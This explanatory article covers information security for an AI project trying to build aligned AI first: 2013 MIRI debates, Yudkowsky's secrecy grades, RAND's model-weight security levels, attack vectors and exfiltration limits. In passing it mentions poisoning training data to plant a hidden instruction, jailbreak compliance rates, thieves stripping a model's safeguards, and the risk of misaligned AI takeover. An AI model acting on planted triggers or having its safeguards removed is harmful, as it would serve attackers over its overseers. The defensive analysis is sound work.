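# Information security for a project that means to build friendly AI first

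## The plan to build a friendly AI first, and what it must keep secret

Information security, in a project that builds advanced AI, means protecting the project's models and research from theft, leaks and tampering. Every technology company does some of this, but it matters more in a strategy for surviving advanced AI in which a careful project tries to build a safe system before a careless one builds a dangerous system. The careful project must be far enough ahead of its nearest rival to spend time on safety work without being overtaken. It loses some or all of that lead if a rival gets its model or methods.

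The people who first debated this strategy had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They wanted the first AGI to be a friendly AI, a highly capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. Most researchers today say "aligned AI". The older term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, whose *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features and cognitive architecture he thought a benevolent AI would need. An unfriendly AI is a highly capable AI with other goals, even if it isn't hostile to people.

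### Why the dangerous kind looked easier to build

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its stated mission in 2011 was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. According to MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), the main problem was that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. MIRI was more concerned about this gap in knowledge than about villains. On that view, a well-meaning team with a working AGI but no theory of safety is about as dangerous as a malicious one.

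Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, a transcript from October 2013, contains the fullest early explanation of why the safe version should take longer. In it, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained their strategy to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and to two sceptical researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Muehlhauser guessed that the fastest route to AGI was "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow AI techniques. People who write autopilot software want guarantees about how the system will behave, so they choose a different architecture from the start.

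Yudkowsky added that the order of work matters. A team that starts with a safe architecture will find places in it where any method will do. For example, if one component only has to produce proofs and something else checks them, it hardly matters how the component finds them. A team that starts with a large mix of methods and tries to add safety afterward is in a much worse position, and he thought it might salvage parts of its system but probably not the whole.

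He had two reasons. The first was that each time an AI rewrites its own code, an error can change the goals of every later version. The second was that you can learn little about a superintelligent system from tests on a weak one. He was happy to trust a thousand trials to predict the next if all were drawn from the same distribution, but the conditions a superintelligence would face are not drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

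Steinhardt and Amodei were not persuaded. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research is done, the later in the process safety can be added. Amodei doubted that a component nobody fully understood, such as a vision module, would make an AI dangerous, since the AI could probably learn the module's limits. This disagreement affects how long a project must keep its work secret. If Steinhardt is right, a careful project can use much the same designs as everybody else and finish only a little later, so it has to guard its work for a fairly short time. If Yudkowsky is right, the project must build a different, slower design from the start and stay ahead of people who skip the slow part. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, was pessimistic about staying ahead, arguing that AGI development without any friendliness requirement would probably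 win a race against a provably friendly design. It added that implementation errors would invalidate the proof even for a "provably" friendly system.

### The early plan

Yudkowsky's founding document, *The Plan to Singularity*, originally proposed starting an AI industry and developing AI in the open. He withdrew most of this in a note added soon after the institute was founded in July 2000. The institute no longer planned to use an open-source method, and a private research team would design a "seed AI", an AI that goes on to improve itself.

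Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in his *SIAI CV critique* that the institute's writings implied only one path to friendly AI, which was for the institute to reach it before any other group. By 2013 Yudkowsky's position was somewhat looser. He wrote on LessWrong that success most obviously meant building a friendly AI, but that he would not consider his work wasted if someone else picked it up. He told Karnofsky that the AI did not have to be built at MIRI, as long as the project that built it had taken safety seriously from the start. He added that he had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project thirty years later with useful results.

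The team was to be small, partly for a reason unrelated to secrecy. Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, argued in a comment quoted in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* that a small team can more easily abandon research it cannot show to be safe than a large organisation with momentum and careers at stake. The post replies that philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction, but there is almost no significant problem they agree is solved. If building a friendly AI means settling questions of that sort, the work may take a very long time, and the team would have to keep its secrets throughout.

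### "Presumably, security technology"

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, appears from the replies to have raised the question of theft in a LessWrong thread, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, which references in the comments date to the summer of 2013. He thought a project would have to get most of the way to building an AGI before it could even begin on many of the problems specific to friendliness, and that those problems would then take a long time compared with finishing the rest of the AGI. During that time, the project would know most of what it takes to build an AGI but not how to make one safe. He asked what would stop someone from stealing or leaking the unpublished results.

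Muehlhauser agreed with the premise but thought researchers could start on some friendliness problems right away. He called theft a big worry and said the answer was presumably the kind of security technology that had "mostly worked" for the Manhattan Project and for secret projects of the US National Security Agency (NSA). He added that a single donor could discreetly fund some versions of the team. This did little to reassure Wei Dai, who thought attack was far easier than defence in information security. He also thought a hidden team would have trouble recruiting and would have fewer people to catch mistakes.

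This answer is thin, and Muehlhauser hardly pretended otherwise. The Manhattan Project had the army, a closed town in New Mexico and wartime law behind it. It also practised compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information their work required. Even so, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. The NSA was already a poor example when Muehlhauser gave it, because in June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, had handed journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. MIRI was a small charity that relied on public donations. It had released its *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* in an effort to be more transparent, which was sensible for a charity but an awkward start for a project that would need such strict secrecy.

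The material could also do harm. Wei Dai noted that MIRI was then working on decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't yet proved), and he expected progress on both to bring AGI nearer. Yudkowsky said in the same thread that information that shortens the time to AGI should mostly stay unpublished.

Shulman argued that if ten to fifty people could solve AI safety and build AGI in under fifty years, then a few hundred AIs of not very superhuman ability, running 1,200 times faster than a person, should manage it in less than a month. The speed alone turns fifty years into about two weeks. He thought people could restrain and monitor such AIs and use their work to improve the controls step by step. He also noted that in past technological arms races, the follower has usually trailed the leader by more than a month, even with espionage. If he is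 right, a project that reaches AGI needs its security to hold for weeks afterward rather than decades.

Wei Dai doubted this for two reasons. He argued that the AIs would have to run with almost no human monitoring to do fifty years of work in a month, and he expected them to be better at improving AI than at the philosophical part of making it safe. Shulman conceded that a strong skew of that sort would make things worse, though he thought it left plenty of options. Neither could test the claim in 2013, and it remains the main reason people who agree that secrecy matters can disagree enormously about how much is needed.

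### What there is to protect

The participants in 2013 spoke of "results", meaning mathematics and designs. A modern project has something more valuable to lose, its model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model without paying to train it. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief does not automatically learn how to train the next model.

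Building a model requires algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how. These are spread over code, documents and people's heads, and what people know can't be locked away. A project protects its insights partly by closure, its ability to keep results inside a trusted group instead of publishing them by default. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI had adopted a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online, and Axios called MIRI's step the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness.

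Closure is the project's policy on what to disclose. Operational security, or opsec, consists of the practical measures that stop outsiders and disloyal insiders from obtaining the rest. In 2017, Yudkowsky counted both among the requirements for an adequate AGI project.

Working only on safety doesn't solve the problem, because safety research also produces general AGI knowledge. In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, Gooen and Shovelain present a simple model that uses a project's friendliness ratio and leakage ratio to limit how much AGI knowledge it may produce per unit of friendliness knowledge before it does more harm than good. The less AGI knowledge a project leaks, the more it can produce within that limit. Neither kind of knowledge has an agreed unit, so the model is better for understanding the trade-off than for calculating it.

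The project must also keep its progress secret. A rival who knows only that a certain approach has worked can drop the alternatives, and one who hears that the leader is nearly finished may start to cut corners. In July 2011 a LessWrong poster went further, in *Self-improving AGI*, and proposed hiding the nature of the work from the public as well. A semi-covert international effort, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would admit to building a roughly human-level AI but not disclose that the AI could improve itself. Other commenters objected for practical reasons. Fewer people would read the code, so more mistakes would survive, and cryptographers already distrust any system whose designers won't publish it. Secret teams would not warn one another off dangerous lines of research. If people caught the project lying about its aims, it could not expect them to believe its assurances about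 safety. The original poster accepted these drawbacks and added that a leak would bring a fatal public backlash.

### What can go wrong, and who would do it

Security engineers divide protection into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and a rival who copies the model's weights breaches it. Integrity means that nobody alters something without authority. An intruder breaches it by slipping poisoned examples into the training data so that the finished model obeys a hidden instruction. Availability means that the owners can use something when they need it, and an attacker who wipes the saved copies of a half-trained model may set the project back by months. Discussions of secrecy tend to cover only confidentiality. But for a project that exists to build an AI with the right goals, tampering could be worse than theft,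 because the project might deploy the altered system itself.

The adversaries differ in their aims and resources. Rival firms want to catch up, and can often do so without a break-in, by hiring people or studying products. Criminals mostly want money and will sell, ransom or misuse whatever they find. States may want the technology for military or economic advantage, and the most capable can combine hacking with spies, bribery and legal pressure on people within their reach. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights by the attacker it should withstand, from amateurs at security level 1 (SL1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. A matching scale from 2026, ISL1 to ISL5, covers algorithmic insights.

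An insider is anyone with legitimate access who leaks, steals or is exploited by others. Some insiders act for money, some for a foreign service and some from conscience. *Snowdenizing UFAI*, a LessWrong post from December 2013, expressed the hope that dissidents inside government or corporate AGI projects would report unsafe work to the public or to allies among friendly AI researchers. A careful project would also employ people with consciences, and some of them might decide that their own project was unsafe and report it.

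The leading projects are now large companies with thousands of employees, including Anthropic, which Amodei, one of the sceptics of 2013, co-founded and runs. They make their money by selling access to their models, which lets customers collect a model's outputs and train another model on them to copy some of its abilities. The people in the 2013 exchange did not discuss this method, called distillation. A company that stops publishing its research and locks away its weights still has to give its customers these outputs.

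## Why a careful project needs a lead, and how a leak ends it

A careful project needs its lead for safety work that a careless project would skip. The argument that it must therefore guard its secrets has four premises:

1. Making a powerful AI safe takes extra time, even after the project knows how to build a dangerous one.
2. Rivals won't wait for the careful project to finish.
3. A rival who steals the project's work can build a dangerous AI sooner.
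4. A thief can remove the safeguards from a stolen system.

If all of these are true, a leak during the safety work ends the project's lead and also gives a dangerous AI to people who could not yet have built one. Humanity would then have been better off if the careful project had never begun.

The size of the lead depends partly on how much researchers publish. In *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) guessed that the leader might be a couple of years ahead of the nearest follower if developers share little, and a few months ahead if they share a lot. With complete openness there would be no lead. He thought having no lead could be fatal if making the AI safe takes significant extra work once the AI is complete. It could also be fatal if a safe AI at first performs much worse than an unsafe one, because a project that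 accepts this handicap falls behind even if it finishes on time. He advised staying open for now but developing the ability to stop sharing science and algorithms until sharing is safe.

### Yudkowsky's standard for an adequate project

The most detailed version of the argument is in Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). He wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what qualities a good AGI project would have. MIRI staff wanted to publish it for years but never managed a rewrite they liked, and in May 2022 they released the old draft with light edits.

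Closure and opsec are two of his six requirements. The third is trustworthy command, which requires the people with legal and practical control to understand how hard and dangerous alignment is. He wanted this to include the whole board, which should not object if the technical leaders could erase the disks should the board suddenly try to publish the AI. The project also needs a credible commitment to the common good. It needs what he called alignment mindset, which requires someone with technical control to be able to invent deep new safety measures and everyone to expect the work to be terribly difficult. Finally, it needs enough money, talent and computing power to stay a year or more ahead of less cautious projects. He rated a two-year lead adequate.

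The researcher had asked for minimal, adequate and good performance on each requirement. Yudkowsky replied that he tends to see only "adequate" and "not adequate", but he supplied a scale anyway. These are his grades for closure and opsec:

| Grade | Closure | Opsec |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff accept that some people want to keep code and some ideas secret. Nobody has to publish, but holding back carries a moderate personal cost. | Random people can't wander through the building. |
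| Improving | Some staff understand why certain work must stay secret, and they form a closed group with the leaders' approval. | Your little brother can't steal the work. The project encrypts its files, and members of the closed group sign non-disclosure agreements. |
| Adequate | Everyone understands and agrees with closure. The project restricts any information that some staff don't need. | Major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without a non-routine effort. All staff pass screening like that for a government security clearance. The AGI code runs in a guarded server room with no outside network connection, not on a commercial cloud. |
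| Excellent | No such grade | Military or national-security grade |

Moving from "improving" to "adequate" opsec is a very large step, from keeping out a curious relative to keeping out a foreign intelligence service. Even an adequate project could lose its code to a government that made a special effort. Yudkowsky hesitated to ask for more because he didn't see how a project could get military-grade protection while keeping its command trustworthy. RAND's later scale for model weights, SL1 to SL5, covers a similar range of attackers. Yudkowsky also pointed out that when two projects merge, the result is only as secure as the weaker one. If one screens all its staff and the other only has them sign agreements, the merged project has unscreened staff.

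He set the bar this high because he thought the project would most likely spend at least a year with an AGI that it could not yet align well enough for even the minimal task of preventing anyone else from destroying the world soon afterward. During that time, anyone with the code could strip out safety features, give up transparency for capability and run the system at full power, which he thought would destroy the world immediately.

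If the code reached the wider world during that year, he thought catastrophe would follow automatically. If it reached several major actors, such as state intelligence agencies, he thought catastrophe extremely likely, because the leaders of at least one would get the alignment question wrong and all of them would fear one another. If only the key ideas and lessons about architecture leaked, he guessed that a rival could build an unsafe AGI in less time and with 10% as much labour.

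The year and the 10% are Yudkowsky's own guesses, made five years before ChatGPT. His argument depends only on the first number being large and the second small.

Finishing first would not end the danger either. In his scenario, the first usable AGI would be far weaker than a true superintelligence, because its designers would have given up so much capability to keep it understandable. It could not defend anyone against an unrestrained superintelligence, so its operators would have to stop other projects from building one. The lead has to be long enough for this intervention as well as the safety work.

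In 2017 he thought no project was close to adequate. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the obvious candidate to build a big enough lead, but it would have to publish less to keep one. He believed its chief, Demis Hassabis, had been trying to build such a lead until Elon Musk started "an openness fad and an arms race". He rated OpenAI further behind.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration. All of them are invented except the 10%, which is Yudkowsky's guess.

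Suppose the leader reaches dangerous capability at month 12 and needs until month 24 to make its system safe. The nearest rival, working alone, would also reach dangerous capability at month 24, so the leader has just enough time.

Now suppose the leader's design leaks at month 12. The rival has 12 months of work left, and the leak cuts this to 10%, or 1.2 months. The rival arrives at month 13.2, when the leader has had 1.2 of the 12 months it needed.

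More generally, let *t* be the month of the leak, *R* the month in which the rival would otherwise have arrived, and *f* the fraction of the rival's remaining work that is still necessary after the leak. The rival then arrives at month *t* + *f* × (*R* − *t*). A few cases show how much depends on what leaks and when:

| Leak | Work the rival still has to do | Rival arrives | Months the leader gets for safety |
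|---|---|---|---|
| None | All of it | Month 24 | 12 |
| A few useful methods, at month 12 | 50% | Month 18 | 6 |
| The main ideas, at month 12 | 10% | Month 13.2 | 1.2 |
| The working system, at month 12 | Almost none | Month 12 | 0 |
| The main ideas, at month 20 | 10% | Month 20.4 | 8.4 |

Month 12 is the worst time for a leak, because the leader has just learned how to build something dangerous and has done none of the work to make it safe. An earlier leak, which the formula doesn't cover, would give away less because the leader wouldn't yet know everything.

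A bigger lead is a poor substitute for security. For the leader to keep its full 12 months after a 10% leak at month 12, the rival would have to be ten years behind. Yudkowsky described a project that could spend ten extra years on alignment, but he called it "unrealistic".

### How long safety takes, and when

People who think the safety work needs extra time disagree about how much. In the comments under Yudkowsky's document, Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes the institute's 2017 strategy, which predicted "long, multi-year delays" for most kinds of AGI if developers tried to align them after the fact. Dario Amodei doubted Yudkowsky's reasons for a slower design in 2013, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls on companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as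 saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the world is not on course to have enough. He and his colleagues propose delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

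The estimates run from about a year to more than a decade, and none is based on a measurement. Amodei wants his year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, while Yudkowsky's year comes after the project has a system that could destroy the world. A leak does much less damage in Amodei's version, because the thief gets a model that isn't yet capable of the worst harm.

Whether the work can happen early is therefore as important as how long it takes. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, which suggests that researchers can do a good deal now. But *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan that accompanies the AI Futures Project's proposal, gives two reasons to leave much of the work until late. More capable AIs can do more of the safety research themselves, and researchers learn more from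 studying powerful systems than weak ones. A project that follows this reasoning does most of its safety work at the end, when the secrets it could lose are most dangerous.

If Yudkowsky was right in 2013 that safety has to be part of the design from the beginning, safety work slows the careful project throughout, and its lead shrinks every month. A rival could take the project's best ideas at any point and leave out that work.

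### Whether rivals would wait

In September 2026, the heads of the leading companies came close to saying they would slow down. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's proposal. But Musk heavily qualified his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. That would do little to help a careful project stay ahead, because a rival would still have its unreleased model, and a thief could steal it.

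Governments were less willing. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times newspaper called the proposal an attempt to exclude China from AI governance. The commentator Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described the current situation as an outright race for market share and investors' money. The company heads may well be sincere about wanting to slow down together, but that doesn't mean any of them would slow down alone. The careful project needs rivals who will wait without being sure that everyone else is waiting.

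A rival who has just stolen the leader's work is an even worse prospect. It has already shown that it cares about catching up, and it has less experience with the system than the people who built it. Most thieves who understood the danger might be careful, since they would not want to destroy the world, but the risk grows with the number of thieves. Suppose five governments obtain the code, and each has a 90% chance of handling it safely. If the chances are independent, all five do so only 59% of the time. In practice they would not be independent, because a government that fears the other four has a reason to take more risk.

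Developers already differ in how well they protect their models against misuse. An Anthropic paper, as summarised by the website gu-log (2026), cites a test of models under a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's training to refuse. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and had an interest in citing this result. The test also measured whether models refuse requests, not whether they have good goals.

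### What a thief gains

Stolen ideas help a rival less than stolen weights, because the rival still has to build and train something. Yudkowsky's 10% refers to labour, and saving labour doesn't always save time. The rival may still have to buy chips, build a data centre and wait for a training run. Suppose these take up 6 of the rival's remaining 12 months in the worked example, and the leak shortens only the other 6. The rival then needs 6.6 months instead of 1.2, and the leader gets more than half the safety time it wanted.

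This makes computing power a second line of defence. In a 2026 paper on competition between the United States and China, Anthropic called it the most important ingredient for developing frontier models and said that democracies have a substantial lead in it. A rival that knew exactly how to train a model still couldn't do it without enough chips. But it would have a strong reason to steal the weights, since someone else has already paid for the training.

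A leak also saves a rival less time if the rival was already close behind, since one that is three months behind can gain at most three months. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the gap between closed models and the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, at only a few months. If a dangerous model had a lead that short, theft would be a smaller part of the careful project's problems, because the project could hardly finish a year of safety work even with perfect security.

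The least doubtful step in the argument is that a thief could remove the safeguards. gu-log reports Anthropic's warning that once a developer releases a model's weights, others can take the safeguards out, and a thief with the same files can do the same. Removing them would be even easier in Yudkowsky's scenario, because the leak comes before the safety work is done. The thief would only have to lift temporary restraints on the AGI, such as limits on how fast it runs or how far it may modify itself. A finished friendly AI might be harder to make unsafe. If the methods that make it safe also make it work better, a thief has little reason to remove them.

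### If many people could build one

The argument so far concerns one leader and a few rivals. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Asya Bergal (2020) considered a worse situation, in which a very large number of people can build a dangerous AGI before anyone can build a safe one. She thought this particularly likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI and if progress depends more on software than on computing power. It would also be more likely if individuals' computing power grew quickly and unsafe AGI turned out to be a fairly simple extension of existing techniques.

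Bergal's other condition was that organisations are bad at keeping software secret for long. Their information security might be poor, or attackers might even extort researchers. She doubted that the large AI organisations of 2020 could keep software from motivated, well-resourced attackers. Small teams were already reproducing impressive results soon after the originals, with far fewer resources. She also worried that organisations would stay open because secrecy makes it harder to recruit talented people. She was tentative about all this and asked readers whether the scenario was worth taking seriously.

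The most capable AI still comes from very few developers. Alberto judged in 2026 that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, and the cost of computing power keeps individuals far from it. But that barrier applies to training, and if someone stole a frontier model's weights and published them, nobody else would have to train the model. A theft could therefore bring the world much closer to Bergal's scenario.

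Bergal also mentioned a case in which somebody builds a safe AGI first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe ones that soon follow. Yudkowsky later came to expect something like this. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that even a few projects working together could not stop another developer from building an AGI that kills everyone "3 months or 2 years later". If he is right, even perfect secrecy could only delay that outcome.

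### If the lead is only a few months

The AI Futures Project's draft roadmap was written for roughly this case.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan for a responsible company that has a lead of 1 to 12 months and whose leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the chance of an AI takeover. The company keeps improving its AI until it is capable enough to take over AI research and safety research. Then it pauses and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy enough for that job. It saves a little of the lead so that the AI can also proceed carefully once it is in charge. Even with this plan, the summary describes a takeover by misaligned AI as "arguably the most likely outcome".

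Carl Shulman argued in 2013 that a few months could be enough for more safety research than usual if AI speeds up the work. In the worked example, the leak left the leader 1.2 months to do 12 months of work, which would be exactly enough if the leader's AIs made the work go ten times faster. But a thief who had the same AIs could use them to build an unsafe system faster.

Poor security can also change the best use of a short lead. If a foreign rival advances mainly by stealing models and algorithms, the leader can't get further ahead by working faster, because the rival soon steals each improvement. According to the same summary, slowing down early is then "basically free", since the rival slows down too. This works only if the other companies in the leader's country agree to slow down. All of them, including the leader, could then move at the pace the rival would manage without stolen work,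 and use the extra time for safety.

80,000 Hours describes Kokotajlo's current proposal as a verified deal between the United States and China to slow down, with radical transparency and wide access to AI. This plan doesn't depend on one project's lead. Theft would still matter under a slowdown, particularly one that only some countries had joined. The Indian Express reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft as part of his own plan, so that China doesn't overtake the United States and its allies while they slow down.

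### If the leader is careless

All of this assumes the leading project is the careful one. If it isn't, good security protects the lead of a project that won't use that lead for safety, and keeps outsiders from seeing what is wrong. Closure and opsec are two of Yudkowsky's six requirements, and a project could meet both while failing the other four. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that no existing AGI project was anywhere near adequate on all six.

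Anthropic presents itself as a careful leader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that mistakes by developers can make the risks much worse, but considers Anthropic's best practices "still woefully inadequate". Under its strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its good practices. Mowshowitz notes that this is not a plan to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own race toward superintelligence encourages its rivals to race as well.

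Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei, who proposes to set the pace, runs the company that is currently winning. A careless leader would also claim to be careful, and might believe it. Outsiders can't tell whether the leader is careful without seeing some of what the company keeps secret. This is one reason Amodei's proposal would place independent evaluators inside the companies, with access like employees have.

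## Protecting model weights from theft and tampering

An outside evaluator with an employee's access is one more person whom a spy could bribe or impersonate. The added danger depends on what an employee can access and how hard it is to get a model's weights out of the building. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines this problem and introduced the scale from SL1 to SL5. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior people at frontier AI companies and six government information security specialists, about which attacks work and what stops them.

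RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than ideas. An engineer can memorise a model's design, and many engineers have to know it. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the files. Even so, RAND had already counted one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

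RAND sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by operational capacity, meaning the money, skill, staff and infrastructure behind a single operation. Each security level consists of the measures needed to stop the class with the same number, including everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions at this level | Independent layers of security |
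|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login, access logs, software updates and basic staff training | None set |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of every sensitive action, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | None set |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Central storage of weights, narrow software interfaces, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme | Two |
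| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, audited hardware, vetting of investors | Four |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete network isolation, supervision of everyone with access, formally verified hardware, protection equal to that for Top Secret material | Eight |

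SL2 mostly means applying familiar measures everywhere. From SL3 upward, the project assumes the attacker already has something valuable, such as a valid login or a software flaw that nobody else knows about. It therefore needs independent layers, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights. RAND puts disgruntled employees in the same class as crime syndicates because robust protection against either takes about the same investment, though not all of the same measures. A project that stops at SL2 hasn't prepared for insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks remaining at that level.

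SL4 and SL5 concern the same states and differ in how badly a state wants the model. The top cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers in its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" stop most of them. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to achieve it.

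The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), first published in March 2026, is the task force's first draft of the requirements. Security staff from the leading laboratories helped with the draft, though this doesn't commit their employers to it. The standard describes an OC5 operation as comparable to a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and access that a state has built up over decades. The June 2026 version contains 43 controls in 10 families. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and it supplements the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

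### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine groups. Four of the groups cover ordinary hacking, in which attackers run unauthorised code, obtain somebody's credentials, break the access control system, or bypass it. These attacks can start far from the data centre. A breach at the password manager company LastPass began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's makers had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

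One group of attacks is specific to AI and includes exploiting flaws in machine learning software and distillation, which requires no break-in. The other groups cover eavesdropping and access to isolated networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence. Physical entry ranges from an unauthorised device left in a room to a military takeover. Human intelligence includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired.

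The experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. For example, RAND (2024) put an amateur's chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine learning software at under 20%, and a top state's at over 80%. A famous company will face many such operations. If ten attackers each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

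An attack counts as successful here if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if it doesn't reach them on its own, since real operations combine several vectors. But many vectors offer separate routes to the same files, so strong protection against one doesn't protect against another. Eight of the 38 vectors are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for state attackers. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those eight.

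These scores are informed opinion, which RAND describes as a conceptual centre of what the experts believed. The experts mostly agreed about weak attackers and ordinary hacking, but not about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND suspected its list understates the danger, partly because many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also assumed that the spies are foreign, and a company whose own government is willing to spy on it or raid it has a much harder problem.

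### Fewer copies and narrower access

A security team can't protect a copy of the weights that it doesn't know about. RAND therefore recommends gathering all copies on a small number of controlled and monitored machines, and many of its other measures depend on this one. An attacker who finds a forgotten copy on a weaker server can bypass the other protections. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in a May 2025 talk that AI researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops. She predicted that companies would increasingly keep weights only in data centres (Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

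The next step is to reduce the number of people who can open the files. Some of RAND's experts said that weights can't be secure unless this number falls to the low tens, while others said that such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

A narrow interface makes the disagreement less serious. The project keeps the weights and gives researchers a program that accepts a few kinds of request and returns only the answers. A researcher might send the model a prompt, or ask how strongly one of its components responded, but could not copy the weights. If the interface is good, hundreds of people can use the model while only a few have the access needed to steal it. The program should be simple and contain as little outside code as possible, because any addition could have a flaw that exposes the weights.

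Even those few people must not be able to act alone. At SL3, RAND calls for more than one person to approve any sensitive action involving the weights. Thiergart and colleagues go further and suggest splitting the secret needed for such an action, so that no single person holds all of it. At least one approver must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The US catalogue they build on adds that organisations should consider rotating these duties, since two people who always work together have more opportunity to conspire. A spy would then have to recruit at least two people, and approaching the second would add to the risk of exposure.

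### Limiting how fast data can leave

A frontier model's size becomes an advantage when the project limits how much data can leave the place where it keeps the weights.

A model with one trillion parameters of one byte (eight bits) each has 8 trillion bits of weights. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (one billion bits) a second, a thief can copy them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit (one million bits) a second, copying them takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. In general, copying *N* parameters of *b* bits each at *r* bits a second takes *N* × *b* / *r* seconds.

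The thief would also need the entire connection for those 93 days, and someone would probably notice that no other traffic was getting through. If the thief could use only 1% of it unnoticed, the copy would take about 25 years. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve these times but make the copy less accurate. Using two connections would halve them again, so the limit has to apply to all connections combined.

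Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it would hold even if an intruder controlled all the software and nobody detected the theft. Most computer security measures, by contrast, depend on nobody having made a mistake. But the researchers note that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave.

A bandwidth of 1 megabit a second is probably enough for a model that a company uses only internally. At roughly four bytes of text per token (a token is a word or part of a word), it carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which is a lot of text for a research group to read.

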